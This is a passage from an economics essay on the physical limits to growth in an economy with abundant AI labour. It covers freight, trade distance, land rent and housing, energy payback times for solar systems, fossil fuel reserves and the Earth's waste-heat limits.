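where h is the hourly cost of the driver and vehicle, and k measures the cost of drag. The cheapest speed is (h/2k)^(1/3). At an average of about 46 mph, which ATRI's figures for one part of the industry imply, a driver costs $47 an hour and the lorry and trailer $18. If drag accounts for half the fuel bill at 60 mph, removing the driver lowers the cheapest speed from about 79 mph, above most US speed limits, to 52 mph. A lorry that slowed from 60 to 52 mph would use a quarter less energy against drag. This leaves out the value of the cargo's time, which can be as large as the driver's pay.

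### The long fall in freight costs

Moving a ton one mile by rail in the United States cost 18.5 cents in 1890 and 2.3 cents about a century later, in 2001 dollars, according to *Cities, regions and the decline of transport costs* (Glaeser and Kohlhase, 2004). Better engines caused much of this fall, so it is largely a case of ingenuity making a physical task cheaper. Road haulage cost about as much in 1985 as in 1947, partly because of government regulation. After deregulation, it fell from 38 to 28 cents a ton-mile by 1999.

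Glaeser and Kohlhase also compared the cost of a typical journey with the value of the goods. Freight by lorry cost 0.8 percent of the goods' value for electronics, 8.4 percent for basic metal products and 19.4 percent for wood. They argued that economists would do better to assume that moving goods is free than that it is an important part of production.

This is reasonable for electronics but less so for heavy goods, because firms already avoid sending those far. The average wood shipment travelled 287 miles and the average electronics shipment 640. Across all goods, doubling the value per ton was associated with journeys about 25 percent longer. An economy building factories and power stations as fast as it could would move proportionally more steel, cement and ore than the United States did in the 1990s, and freight would matter more. For wood, removing the driver would lower the cost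 of the average lorry journey from 19 to 11 percent of the cargo's value.

Glaeser and Kohlhase stress that moving people remains expensive because their time is valuable. According to Ingenia, people have kept spending about an hour a day on travel even as vehicles got faster. In the thinking-only case, an electrician would still have to travel to every building that needed rewiring.

Productivity in US freight transport rose by 59 percent between 1947 and 2016, compared with 32 percent in the rest of the private economy, according to *The Long-run Effects of Transportation Productivity on the US Economy* (Coşar, Osotimehin and Popov, 2024). The paper used a model with 18 regions and 7 industries to compare the present economy with one where transport productivity was still at its 1947 level. It estimated that the improvement had raised Americans' welfare by 3.3 percent, 2.3 times the gain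 expected from transport's share of the economy. Firms can't substitute lorries for the goods they carry, so transport is a strong complement to those goods, and the effects of higher transport productivity spread along supply chains.

Lorries accounted for 77 percent of US freight spending in the 1990s. If they still do, removing their drivers would cut the freight bill by about a third, which amounts to a productivity gain of roughly 50 percent. That is nearly as large as the whole improvement since 1947, but it would probably raise welfare by less than 3.3 percent, because freight has shrunk from 6 to 2.6 percent of the economy. The gain is worthwhile but small compared with the tenfold increases that other forms of automation might bring.

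### The value of a day

David Hummels and Georg Schaur estimated in 2013 what a day in transit costs by studying how exporters send goods to the United States. If flying a product adds 10 percent to its price and saves 20 days, an exporter who flies it must expect buyers to value each day saved at 0.5 percent of the price or more. From many such choices, they estimated that a day in transit deters trade as much as a tariff of 0.6 to 2.1 percent. Trade in parts and components was the most sensitive to delay.

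If goods lose 1 percent of their value for each day in transit, a lorry carrying $100,000 of goods loses about $42 an hour, nearly as much as its driver earns. A driverless lorry would therefore still have little reason to slow down. This is also why firms fly electronics and ship steel. Electronics were worth about $24 a kilogram in Glaeser and Kohlhase's data, so arriving 20 days sooner saved almost $5 a kilogram. For basic metals the saving was 19 cents a kilogram, which would not pay for the nearly two litres of fuel needed to fly a kilogram 10,000 km.

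Physics accounts for only part of the delay. A ship travelling at 37 km/h covers 10,000 km in 11 days, so if the journey takes three weeks from door to door, almost half of that time is spent on handling and waiting. AI could shorten the waits by scheduling ports better, and robots could speed up the handling. A faster ship would spend less time at sea but would burn far more fuel.

Most of the cost of each day in transit is not physical either. Interest on the goods at 5 percent a year is 0.014 percent of their value a day, less than a fortieth of Hummels and Schaur's lowest figure. Most of the rest must come from things like food spoiling, fashions changing, and production lines standing idle for lack of a part. Firms pay a lot for fast delivery when they have misjudged demand, and better forecasts would reduce that need. Rapid growth would raise the cost of delay. If capital could double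 in a year, the lost return alone would be 0.19 percent a day, or about 4 percent for three weeks at sea, and the wait would also slow the building of new factories.

Some delay occurs while goods wait for border procedures. *Revisiting Time as a Trade Barrier* (2019) found that an extra day of these procedures deters trade as much as a tariff of 0.82 percentage points, mainly because of the time needed to prepare documents. AI can fill in forms in seconds, but governments still decide how many forms to require.

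### Trade and distance

Economists describe how trade falls with distance using a gravity equation, named for its resemblance to Newton's law:

trade between two places = constant × size of one × size of the other / distance^θ

*The Puzzling Persistence of the Distance Effect on Bilateral Trade* (Disdier and Head, 2006) collected 1,467 estimates of θ from 103 papers. The average is about 0.9, which means doubling the distance cuts trade by 46 percent. The effect grew stronger around the middle of the twentieth century and has stayed strong since. A student thesis, *The Persistence of the Distance Effect in Trade* (Dhanani, 2026), extended the collection to 2,700 estimates and again found no decline. Recent values mostly lie between 0.6 and 1.0.

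Freight costs can explain only some of this. Suppose that freight makes up 5 percent of a product's delivered price and rises in proportion to distance. A 1 percent longer journey then raises the price by 0.05 percent. If a 1 percent rise in price cuts sales by about 5 percent, a common estimate for traded goods, trade falls by 0.25 percent. θ would then be about 0.25, little more than a quarter of the measured value. The calculation also implies that θ should shrink as freight gets cheaper, so its persistence is puzzling.

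Within the United States, the effect of distance on trade seems to have shrunk. Coşar and colleagues found that distance reduced manufacturing trade between US regions 14 percent less strongly in 2017 than in 1963, and in their model better transport accounts for a fall of about that size. Goods moving between US regions don't cross customs or language borders, so freight probably makes up more of the effect of distance there than between countries.

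Head and Mayer (2013), in *What separates us?*, concluded that borders and distance reduce international trade by much more than tariffs and transport costs can explain. They attribute much of the remaining reduction to a history of isolation and conflict, which left people in different countries with different tastes and little information about one another. A firm may not know of a good supplier 5,000 km away, or may doubt that a foreign court would enforce a contract.

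Cheap cognitive labour could reduce the information part of this barrier without any change to ships or lorries, since AI can search for suppliers, translate and check a company's record. Trust may take longer to build, and tastes may not converge at all. If better information made distant suppliers more attractive, firms would ship goods further, and transport would use more energy even if vehicles became more efficient.

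## Land and the rent it earns

Location makes some land far more valuable than the rest. Bakker (2023), in *Unveiling the Hidden Impact of Urban Land Rents on Total Factor Productivity*, cites an estimate of $1.74 trillion for all the land in Manhattan, or about $24,000 a square metre. American farmland sells for about a dollar a square metre. Robots could build more towers in Manhattan, but they could not add more land within a short walk of everything already there. Economists call the payment for land itself, excluding any buildings on it, rent. In an economy full of cheap machines, rent's share of income would depend on how easily other inputs can replace land.

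### Ricardo's theory

David Ricardo explained rent in 1817 by comparing good land with the worst land in use. Suppose four farms of the same size would produce 100, 90, 80 and 70 tonnes of grain a year with the same labour and tools. When three farms are enough to feed everyone, a farmer can work the 80-tonne farm rent-free. Competition therefore raises the rent to 20 tonnes on the best farm and 10 on the second. Landowners receive 30 of the 270 tonnes produced, or 11 percent.

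If the population grows and the fourth farm comes into use, the rents rise to 30, 20 and 10 tonnes. Landowners then get 60 of the 340 tonnes produced, or 18 percent, although their land is no more fertile than before. Labour and tools earn only 70 tonnes on each farm.

Better technology lowers rent only when it raises yields faster than demand grows. Suppose a new seed doubles every yield. The two best farms can then grow 380 tonnes between them, which is enough to meet existing demand, so the other two fall idle and total rent drops to 20 tonnes. If demand doubles too, all four farms come back into use and landowners again receive 18 percent of the harvest.

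Farmland's value and rent have fallen relative to national income, because people eat only so much. Bakker notes that farmland in France was worth four to five years of national income around 1700 and that its value is now negligible by comparison. *Taxable Rent More Than Enough After Professor Gaffney* (Batt, 2011) quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who puts farmland rents at 23 percent of national income in the past and all land rents at only a few percent today. *Measuring Factor Income Shares at the Sector Level* (Valentinyi and Herrendorf, 2008) finds that land's share of income is far larger in agriculture than in any other US sector, so the move out of farming also lowered land's overall share.

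### When everything else is abundant

The production function used earlier for cognitive labour also shows what happens to land's share of income. If T is the quantity of land and X is everything else, then

land's share / everything else's share = constant × (X/T)^((1−σ)/σ)

When σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 1, the exponent is zero and land's share of income stays constant. When σ is below 1, the share rises as X grows. The table starts with land's share at 10 percent.

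| σ | Land's share after X grows 10-fold | Land's share after X grows 100-fold | Output after X grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 92% | 9.2 times |
| 0.8 | 16% | 26% | 46 times |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 63 times |
| 2 | 3% | 1% | 83 times |

In the bottom right of the table, land hardly matters. In the top row, the number of workers and machines grows a hundredfold but their combined income falls by 16 percent, while landowners' income rises 84-fold.

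Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, reach the same conclusion from a model of full automation. If production needs something nobody can reproduce, such as land, human wages eventually fall and the owners of that input receive all the gains. Research would shift towards getting more out of each hectare, and with σ below 1 the economy could grow in the long run only as fast as that research progressed. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) adds that a fixed input makes wages start falling at an earlier stage of automation.

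Workers could lose even if factories needed no land, because people need somewhere to live. Korinek and Stiglitz describe rich property owners taking the homes near a city's centre while workers move to the edge and commute for longer. They also point out that a government could tax land rent and share out the revenue without reducing production, because the tax would not reduce the supply of land. This would change who receives the rent but would not make land less scarce.

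How far rents rise also depends on how much people buy as goods get cheaper. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows that automation raises the rent of a fixed good only if total spending on the automated goods falls. In the simplest version of the model, land rent equals the money people don't spend on automated goods. If people have $100 and spend $40 on automated goods, rent is $60. If the price of those goods then falls to a tenth and people buy five times as many, they spend $20 and rent rises to $80. If they buy fifteen times as many, they spend $60 and rent falls to $40. The share of US business income that pays for computers has been falling, which suggests that lower spending and higher rent is the more typical case.

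### Land's share today

Bakker estimates that land rents are about 24 percent of GDP in South Korea, 21 percent in Britain and 10 percent in Germany. He gets these figures by assuming that land earns the same rate of return as buildings and machines do after subtracting wear. For example, an economy might have a GDP of 100, of which 40 doesn't go to labour. If its buildings and machines are worth 300 and lose 12 a year to wear, and its land is worth 200, then the 28 left after wear is a return of 5.6 percent on the combined 500. Land therefore earns 11.2, or about 11 percent of GDP.

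The true figures are probably lower, because landowners get part of their return from rising land prices rather than rent. Still, Clark's estimate of a few percent looks too low for crowded countries. Barker (2006) put land rents in large US urban areas at 15 to 27 percent of personal income.

Land makes up a bigger share of wealth. The ONS's *The national balance sheet and capital stocks, preliminary estimates, UK* (2026) values UK land at £6.9 trillion, or 52 percent of the country's net worth, and puts household land at 42 percent of household net worth. Larson (2015), an economist at the agency that compiles US GDP, wrote that no current and complete estimate of the value of US land existed. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2025) put the real estate of households and nonprofit organisations, including buildings, at a third of national wealth.

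Singapore suggests how much a fixed amount of land can hold back an economy as its capital and skills grow. Between 1970 and 2019 its capital stock grew 39-fold, its human capital (workers weighted by their skills) 15-fold, and its output 24-fold. If land didn't matter, the extra capital and skills alone should have raised output 27-fold, which seems to imply that technology got worse. Bakker argues that land takes about 25 percent of Singapore's income, in which case the extra capital and skills would have raised output only 11-fold, and better technology must account for the rest. The example is suggestive at best, because the 25 percent is inferred from other countries' population density.

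Even a share that high would not rule out very fast growth at σ = 1. *Explosive growth from AI automation* calculates that growth can become explosive if doubling every input that an economy can accumulate multiplies output by at least 2^0.68, or about 1.6. Fixed inputs could then take up to 32 percent of income. At σ = 0.5, however, a land share that starts at 10 percent exceeds 32 percent once all other inputs have grown a little over fourfold.

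### Why houses became expensive

Long-run house prices suggest that σ is below 1. In *No Price Like Home*, Knoll, Schularick and Steger (2017) collected house prices for 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012. After inflation, houses cost about the same in the mid-twentieth century as in the nineteenth, and then prices rose strongly. Rising land prices explain about 80 percent of the increase since the Second World War, much more than the cost of rebuilding the houses does.

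Australia is an extreme case. According to MacroBusiness' *Australia's residential land bubble swells* (2025), the total value of its homes and their land rose from 2.0 times GDP in 1988–89 to 4.0 times in 2024–25. Without the land, the homes rose only from 0.88 to 1.0 times GDP, so land now makes up 75 percent of the value of Australian housing.

Rognlie (2016) found a similar pattern in capital's share of income. Scarcer land and costlier building reduced the amount of housing, but rents per home rose by more than enough to offset this, so housing's share of income rose. When σ is below 1, an input's share rises as it becomes scarcer. Farmland's share fell because rising yields made it less scarce relative to demand.

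### Area, location and permission

Nearly all of this value comes from where the land is and what its owners may build on it, and very little comes from a shortage of land in total. British farmland costs roughly £10,000 an acre, or £2.50 a square metre. At that price, all the land in the United Kingdom would be worth about £0.6 trillion, less than a tenth of its actual value.

Location matters because people and firms want to be near one another. In 2006, five urban areas accounted for nearly half the value of all US urban land. Bakker finds that output rises with density but land values rise more, so landowners' share of income grows as people crowd together.

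Adding a floor to a tall building needs no more land, so if anyone could build upwards freely, the price of a flat would fall towards the cost of adding one more at the top. Suppose that cost is $600,000, including a normal profit, and the flat sells for $1 million. The $400,000 difference is the value of permission to build.

Glaeser and Gyourko (2018), in *The Economic Implications of Housing Supply*, compared house prices across US cities with the lowest price at which a builder could make a profit. Prices are far above that level in the San Francisco area, which is growing and tightly regulated. In Detroit, where demand collapsed but the houses remained, prices fell and builders put up very few new homes.

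In *America's Housing Supply Problem* (2025), the same economists examined places that used to build quickly, such as Atlanta, Dallas and Phoenix. Building has slowed there too, and across the country prices have risen most where new supply has fallen most. If the housing stock had grown as fast from 2000 to 2020 as in the previous two decades, the US would have 15 million more homes, about a tenth more than it has.

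Davis Vanguard's *The Suburban Frontier Is Closing* (2025) argues from this research that the cause is regulation rather than a lack of space. In Miami, 44 percent of new housing was built in low-density areas in the 1970s, compared with 12 percent in the 2010s. But Miami is a poor example because it is bounded by the sea and protected wetland, and running out of suburban land would also make a city build more densely. Atlanta and Dallas are better evidence because both have plenty of open land around them.

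Prices may exaggerate the shortage. Glaeser and Gyourko (2025) acknowledge research by Raven Molloy and colleagues showing that rents often rise much less than prices in the most expensive US markets. Some of the gap between price and cost therefore reflects what buyers will pay for an asset rather than a shortage of housing. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the world's urban scarcity is due to legal restrictions, but the share appears to be large in cities like San Francisco.

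Permission also determines who benefits from cheap construction. If robots halved the cost of the extra flat to $300,000 and the city allowed no more flats than before, the price would stay at $1 million and the value of permission would rise to $700,000. If the city lifted its limits on building, the price would fall towards $300,000. AI could write better planning applications and help officials check them faster, but voters and councils would still decide how many to approve.

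### Land for energy

Energy production would be the largest new use of land in a growing electric economy. Engineers compare energy sources by power density, the average power supplied per square metre of land. A sunny region receives about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night. Solar panels turn a fifth of that into electricity, but they cover only about 30 percent of a solar farm because they would otherwise shade one another. After other losses, the whole site supplies about 10 watts per square metre.

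The world uses energy at a rate of about 19 terawatts, counting fuel before engines and power stations burn it. The land needed to supply that is

area = power / power density = 19 × 10¹² W / 10 W/m² = 1.9 million km²

Farmland, including pasture, covers about 48 million km².

| Source | Typical power density (W/m²) | Area for present energy use (million km²) | Compared with all farmland |
|---|---|---|---|
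| Solar farms | 10 | 1.9 | 4% |
| Wind farms | 2 | 9.5 | 20% |
| Energy crops | 0.5 | 38 | 79% |

The solar farms would cover slightly more land than the world's towns and cities. An electric economy might need half as much, since motors and heat pumps waste less energy than engines and boilers. Farmers can keep using most of the land between wind turbines. Today's steel industry would need about 120,000 km² of solar farms, a little less than the area of England.

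Fast growth would use up this room quickly. If energy use grew 25-fold, solar farms would cover an area equal to all of today's farmland. That would take about 108 years at 3 percent growth a year, but less than five if energy use doubled every year. Deserts would help, but the whole Sahara could supply only about five times present energy use. Erdil and Besiroglu note that towns and cities occupy only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million km² of habitable land, so area is a distant limit at ordinary growth rates. But if built-up land grew in step with the economy, six doublings would fill almost all the habitable land.

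### Getting more from the same land

People want what land provides, such as food, floor space and access to other people, and they have repeatedly found ways to get more of it from each hectare. This is the main objection to an August 2026 remark by Timothy Taylor, the economist who writes Conversable Economist, that AI "is not going to create more land or natural resources". The remark is also slightly too strong if taken literally, because Singapore has added about a quarter to its land area since the 1960s by filling in the sea.

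Grain yields have roughly tripled since the early 1960s, so farmers feed a much larger population from only slightly more land. AI could speed up plant breeding, though each new variety still needs growing seasons for testing. Photosynthesis also limits yields, since crops turn only around 1 percent of sunlight into food and other plant matter.

Taller buildings do the same for floor space. At $24,000 a square metre, Manhattan land adds $2,400 to the cost of each square metre of floor in a ten-storey building that fills its plot, and $600 in a forty-storey one. Higher floors cost more to build, because the lower floors must carry them and their lifts take up space on every floor below. Better engineering can reduce that cost. In the thinking-only case, builders would remain scarce, while under full automation robots could add floors wherever a city allowed taller buildings.

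Remote work makes distant land a better substitute for central land. If someone values their time at $30 an hour, a home that saves an hour of commuting on 220 days a year is worth an extra $6,600 in annual rent. Going to the office only two days a week cuts that to about $2,600. If AI took over most office work, many people would have no commute, and driverless cars would let others sleep on the way to work.

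Taylor is therefore right about land, but too pessimistic if the remark means that the supply of what land provides is fixed. Higher crop yields, taller buildings and better communication have all kept rents lower than they would otherwise have been, although urban land prices still rose after 1950.

### Why the best locations stay scarce

Some features that people pay for in a location, such as a view, cannot become more plentiful as wealth grows. Suppose 1,000 homes overlook a bay and 100,000 households want one. The rent rises until 99,000 households give up. If everyone becomes ten times richer and is willing to spend the same share of income on the view, every bid rises tenfold and 99,000 households still go without.

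Building towers on the shore would add homes with a view, until the towers began to block one another or spoil the bay. People could also make other places more attractive. With cheap robots, they might build fine parks and concert halls in towns that have neither, which would lower the premium on homes by any one bay. But part of the appeal of a famous address is that it ranks above others, and only 1% of households can live in the most sought-after 1% of homes.

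## Energy supply and the heat it leaves

AI runs on electricity, and nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. An economy with abundant cognitive labour therefore needs power for chips as well as for furnaces and lorries. Its growth rate depends partly on how quickly it can build new power supplies, and its maximum size partly on how much heat the Earth can radiate into space.

### The minimum energy for computing

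Erasing information releases heat. A memory cell may hold a 0 or a 1 before a computer erases it, but afterwards it holds a 0 in either case. Having one possible state instead of two lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much by absorbing heat:

heat per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2

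Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings. This is the Landauer limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. At 20°C, or 293 kelvin, it is 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Cooling the chip does not get round the limit, because even a perfect refrigerator would use as much energy as the colder chip saved.

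Present chips use far more energy than this. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) assumes that a server with eight AI processors performs 3 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and draws about 12 kilowatts. Each operation takes 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 140 million times the limit for erasing one bit. But an arithmetic operation erases many bits. If it erases about 100, the server uses roughly 1.4 million times the limit. Much of the excess goes into moving numbers along wires and keeping signals strong enough to stand out from thermal noise. A computer that never erased anything could in principle go below the limit, but nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

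The same source's central estimate for matching a human brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second, with a plausible range covering four orders of magnitude. On that estimate, a human-level AI draws 400 watts, compared with about 20 for the brain. One AI for each of the world's 8 billion people would draw 3.2 terawatts in total, about as much electricity as the world now uses. At the Landauer limit, each would need less than a thousandth of a watt. Engineers therefore have far more room to reduce the energy used in computing than in steelmaking, where the best plants are already fairly close to the minimum.

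For now, computing uses only a small share of the world's energy. Van de Graaf (2025) estimates in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* that data centres use about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, an average of nearly 50 gigawatts. The steel industry uses about 25 times as much energy. The International Energy Agency expects data-centre demand to more than double by 2030, but published forecasts for that year differ by a factor of nearly seven. More efficient chips may not lower total energy use, because cheaper computing attracts more use.

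The strain on electricity supply is mostly local. Data centres could account for nearly half of new electricity demand in the United States and Japan by 2030, and they already use more than a fifth of Ireland's supply. In 2022, Ireland's grid operator stopped accepting new data centres unless they generated their own power.

### Queues for power equipment

A large technology company can design and build a data centre in 18 to 24 months, according to *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*. A new power station usually takes several years, a large transformer arrives two to four years after the order, and a high-voltage line takes seven to ten years or more. These figures combine different kinds of delay. For equipment, the wait is

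wait = orders ahead / yearly output + time to build one

Suppose a factory makes 100 large transformers a year, takes nine months to build each one and already has 200 orders. A new customer would wait two years and nine months, of which manufacturing takes only nine months. Doubling output would cut the queue from two years to one. Real large transformers do take months rather than years to make, so most of the present wait is probably backlog. Gas turbine makers also have backlogs.

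Much of the delay in building power lines comes from permits, route selection, environmental reviews and lawsuits. AI could draft the applications and run the engineering studies in days, but officials and courts would still have to decide.

AI companies have started to avoid the grid by building their own gas plants. In October 2025 OpenAI and Oracle ordered 2.3 gigawatts of on-site generation for Texas, the largest such order up to then, according to the research company SemiAnalysis. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, counted 75 gigawatts of firm orders by September 2026. That is more than all data centres draw on average today. On-site generation avoids the wait for a power line, but it adds to the queue for turbines. The queue has also attracted new suppliers, such as the Korean manufacturer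 Doosan Enerbility.

If only cognitive labour were automated, manufacturers would still need people to wind transformer coils and assemble turbines, so backlogs could last for years. If physical labour were automated too, manufacturers could expand as fast as they could build factories and get materials.

### How payback time limits growth

Suppose that an economy gets all its energy from one source, such as solar panels. Let P be its power supply and τ the energy payback time, which is how long a new panel takes to produce the energy that went into building it. If the economy uses all its energy to build more panels, then

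dP/dt = P/τ

The solution is exponential growth at a rate of 1/τ. The economy cannot grow faster for long, because it has no other energy to build with. If it puts only a fraction f of its energy into new panels, it grows at f/τ.

Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. An economy relying on them could double its energy supply in 0.69 years if it used all its energy to build more panels. To double every year, it would have to use 69 percent of its energy this way. This limit does not apply yet, because the world can still use coal and gas to build panels. It would start to matter once solar power supplied most of the energy.

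Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, extended the idea to other industries. Building a steel mill takes steel, just as making machine tools takes machine tools, so each industry has a payback time. This is how long the industry takes to produce enough of its own product to replace its equipment, including what its suppliers use. Binder calculated payback times from US industrial data, assuming robots do the work and factories run for long emergency hours.

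| Industry | Payback time with today's energy sources (days) | Payback time with solar electricity (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 30 | 572 |
| Oil and gas | 41 | 4 |
| Machine tools | 29 | 29 |
| Iron and steel | 18 | 19 |
| Data centres | 10 | 10 |

In the solar economy, electricity takes about 1.6 years to make up for the resources used to build its supply, far longer than any other industry. A solar farm has to replace both the gas well and the power station, and electricity has to replace fuel in mines and mills. On these figures, switching to solar power would lengthen the shortest doubling time for the whole economy from about 7 months to 17, before counting any delays. Even if supplying energy took no resources, the maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 a year, the figure with today's energy sources, to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then become the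 bottleneck.

### A solar system that lasts one year

Binder then asked how quickly a solar power system could generate the energy used to build it if engineers designed it for rapid growth. Most of the mass in today's panels helps them survive outdoors for decades. A system that needs only days to generate the energy used to build it can wear out after a year and still produce a large surplus.

Binder's panel is a plastic film that machines would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, little more than office paper. It contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that a thickness of half a thousandth of a millimetre is enough. In a sunny place, the film would supply an average of 40 watts per square metre and generate as much energy as was used to make it in little more than a day.

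Getting the power to users day and night takes more energy than making the panels. Here is the whole system for users 1,000 km away, with storage for the night.

| Component | Energy to build (MJ per watt) | Payback time (days) | Payback time at the thermodynamic floor (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 0.15 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Cables, converters and power line | 0.57 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| Storage | 0.17 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
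| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 | 3.4 |

A system that takes 0.90 million joules to build for each watt it supplies repays them in 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days.

The power line accounts for most of the electrical part. The share of power lost along a line is

loss ∝ resistivity × length × power / (cross-section × voltage²)

Doubling the distance without increasing the loss requires a wire with twice the cross-section as well as twice the length, and so four times as much metal. A higher voltage reduces the metal needed but requires taller towers, and Binder chooses aluminium wires at about 500,000 volts. With storage, the system takes 4.3 days to generate the energy used to build it if people use the power on site, and 28.4 days if they use it 3,000 km away. Moving factories to sunny places would therefore save more energy than perfecting the solar panels. Good planning could find the sites, but goods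 would have to travel further to reach people elsewhere.

The strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy a kilogram of storage material can hold and largely determines how much energy it takes to make that material. Binder's solution is to store energy in iron ore, which takes very little energy to obtain. An iron-air battery turns the ore into iron as it charges and lets the iron rust as it discharges. It returns only about 55 percent of the energy put in, compared with 85 to 90 percent for lithium-ion batteries, but lithium-ion batteries need roughly ten times as much material for the same storage.

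Several parts of this design are not yet used at large scale. The main one is the perovskite tandem cell, which combines two light-absorbing layers. Binder assumes an efficiency of 25 percent, below the laboratory record of 28 percent, but the cells must also last a year outdoors inside a very thin film. The battery needs a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. The design also assumes plenty of robot labour.

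The supply of some minor elements could also be a problem. A system of 18 terawatts, about the world's present energy use, would contain 60,000 tonnes of caesium and 1.6 million tonnes of iodine. Known reserves are at most 190,000 tonnes of caesium and 6.3 million tonnes of iodine. If the system had to be replaced every year without recycling, the caesium would run out in about three years and the iodine in about four. Binder expects that engineers could design cells without caesium and extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost.

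Binder developed the design with the help of the AI model Claude, and nobody has built the complete system. He warns against taking the precise figures too seriously but thinks a payback time of around ten days is fairly robust, because the energy needed to build it is spread over many materials and no single error would change the total much. Even if everything wore out after three months, sooner than planned, replacing it would take only about 11 percent of the energy it had produced.

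### Adding the factories and the delays

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the energy supply to double in about a week, but that leaves out the factories that make the panels, wires and batteries. In a slow-growing economy, their cost hardly matters, because a factory spreads the energy used to build it over decades of production. In an economy growing at a rate g, however, the average factory is only 1/g old, so it has had little time to repay that energy. Binder shows that this raises the payback time from τ to τ + κg, where κ depends on how much energy the factories took to build. The limit on growth becomes

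g = 1/(τ + κg)

For the 1,000 km design, κ is 154 when time is measured in days. This gives a growth rate of 0.054 per day, so the energy supply doubles in 13 days. Aluminium smelting contributes most to κ. A smelting cell takes 16 days to process as much energy as went into building it, which is a small fraction of a normal working life but longer than the doubling time here.

Processing materials and building factories also take time, and energy spent early is energy that the economy could have used to grow.

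| What the estimate includes | Shortest doubling time (days) |
|---|---|
| Energy to build the solar system | 7 |
| The above, plus energy to build the factories | 13 |
| The above, plus time to process materials and build the factories | 16 |
| Energy only, with factories as heavy as today's | 32 |

Even if materials also spend up to twelve days in transit at each step, the shortest doubling time for Binder's designs is still at most about a month. Claude estimated the size of each factory and how long it would take to build, usually two to three weeks. These build times seem very fast, since the best builders today take about six months to finish a large factory, but the estimate assumes that robots work day and night with every part already at hand.

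People could install such a system, but not that quickly. Based on Binder's installation times, about 5 million people would need a year to put up the towers, wires, converters and batteries for 18 terawatts, and doing it in 16 days would take more than 100 million. These figures leave out manufacturing and laying the panels, so the thinking-only case would be even slower.

The 16-day limit applies to energy supply, and other industries could be slower. Binder doubts that mining or smelting would hold back growth much but thinks that robots, vehicles and chips might, because they have longer supply chains. According to an online introduction to Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, his analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but offer very little evidence about how likely it is. The same is true of the 16-day estimate, which makes a lasting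 energy shortage less likely under full automation but doesn't show that anyone would build the system.

### Oil, gas and coal

At first, fossil fuels could support faster growth than today's solar panels, but oil would soon run short. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that about a third of the oil ever extracted, or 500 billion barrels, went into making today's buildings and machines. Building as many again would take a similar amount, plus whatever people burned for other purposes in the meantime.

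| | Oil (billion barrels) | Gas (trillion cubic metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted so far | 1,570 | 150 |
| Still recoverable | 1,500 | 790 |
| Needed to double the economy | 700–1,000 | 75 |
| Needed for a fivefold increase | 2,500–3,500 | 300 |
| Needed for a tenfold increase | More than exists | 675 |

The post's main text says oil would be largely gone after the economy grows fourfold, while its appendix puts the limit at about twofold. The difference seems to depend on whether oil for uses other than construction is counted. Fourfold growth means building three more economies like today's, which would take 1,500 billion barrels for construction alone and leave nothing for cars or heating. Oil could therefore support only one or two doublings. Gas could last for about three, and firms can turn gas or coal into liquid fuel at extra cost.

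Coal would last much longer, because recoverable resources exceed 10 trillion tonnes and people have used only about 400 billion, but burning it would harm the climate before supplies ran out. Burning fossil fuels now releases about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If that rate doubled every year for five years, total emissions over the period would be about 1,700 billion tonnes, enough to warm the planet by about another 0.8°C. A sixth year of doubling would add about as much again.

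Nuclear power avoids these emissions, and Binder calculates that its minimum physically possible payback time could also be days or weeks. He prefers solar because nuclear stations are large and take a long time to build. Fusion reactors would probably take even longer to build.

### How much heat the Earth can shed

Machines eventually turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, whatever its source. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, according to *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential*. World energy use is about 20 terawatts, so the number of doublings before it reaches 1 percent of that sunlight is

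log₂(1,200/20) = 5.9

Energy use would have to double log₂(120,000/20) = 12.6 times to reach all of it. If it doubled every year, it would reach 1 percent in six years and the whole amount in less than thirteen.

The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. If human energy use adds a fraction q to the heat from absorbed sunlight, then, in the simple model that Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use,

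warming = T × [(1 + q)^(1/4) − 1]

where T is the present average temperature, 288 kelvin. The table applies this to energy sources that add new heat, such as nuclear power and fossil fuels.

| Heat added, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Power (TW) | Warming from the heat alone | Doublings from today | Years at 2.3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,200 | 0.7°C | 5.9 | 180 |
| 9% | 10,400 | 6°C | 9.0 | 270 |
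| 72% | 88,000 | 42°C | 12.1 | 365 |
| 100% | 121,000 | 54°C | 12.6 | 380 |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid warming of 6°C could cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. At around 42°C of warming, the upper atmosphere could become so moist that the planet would gradually lose its water to space.

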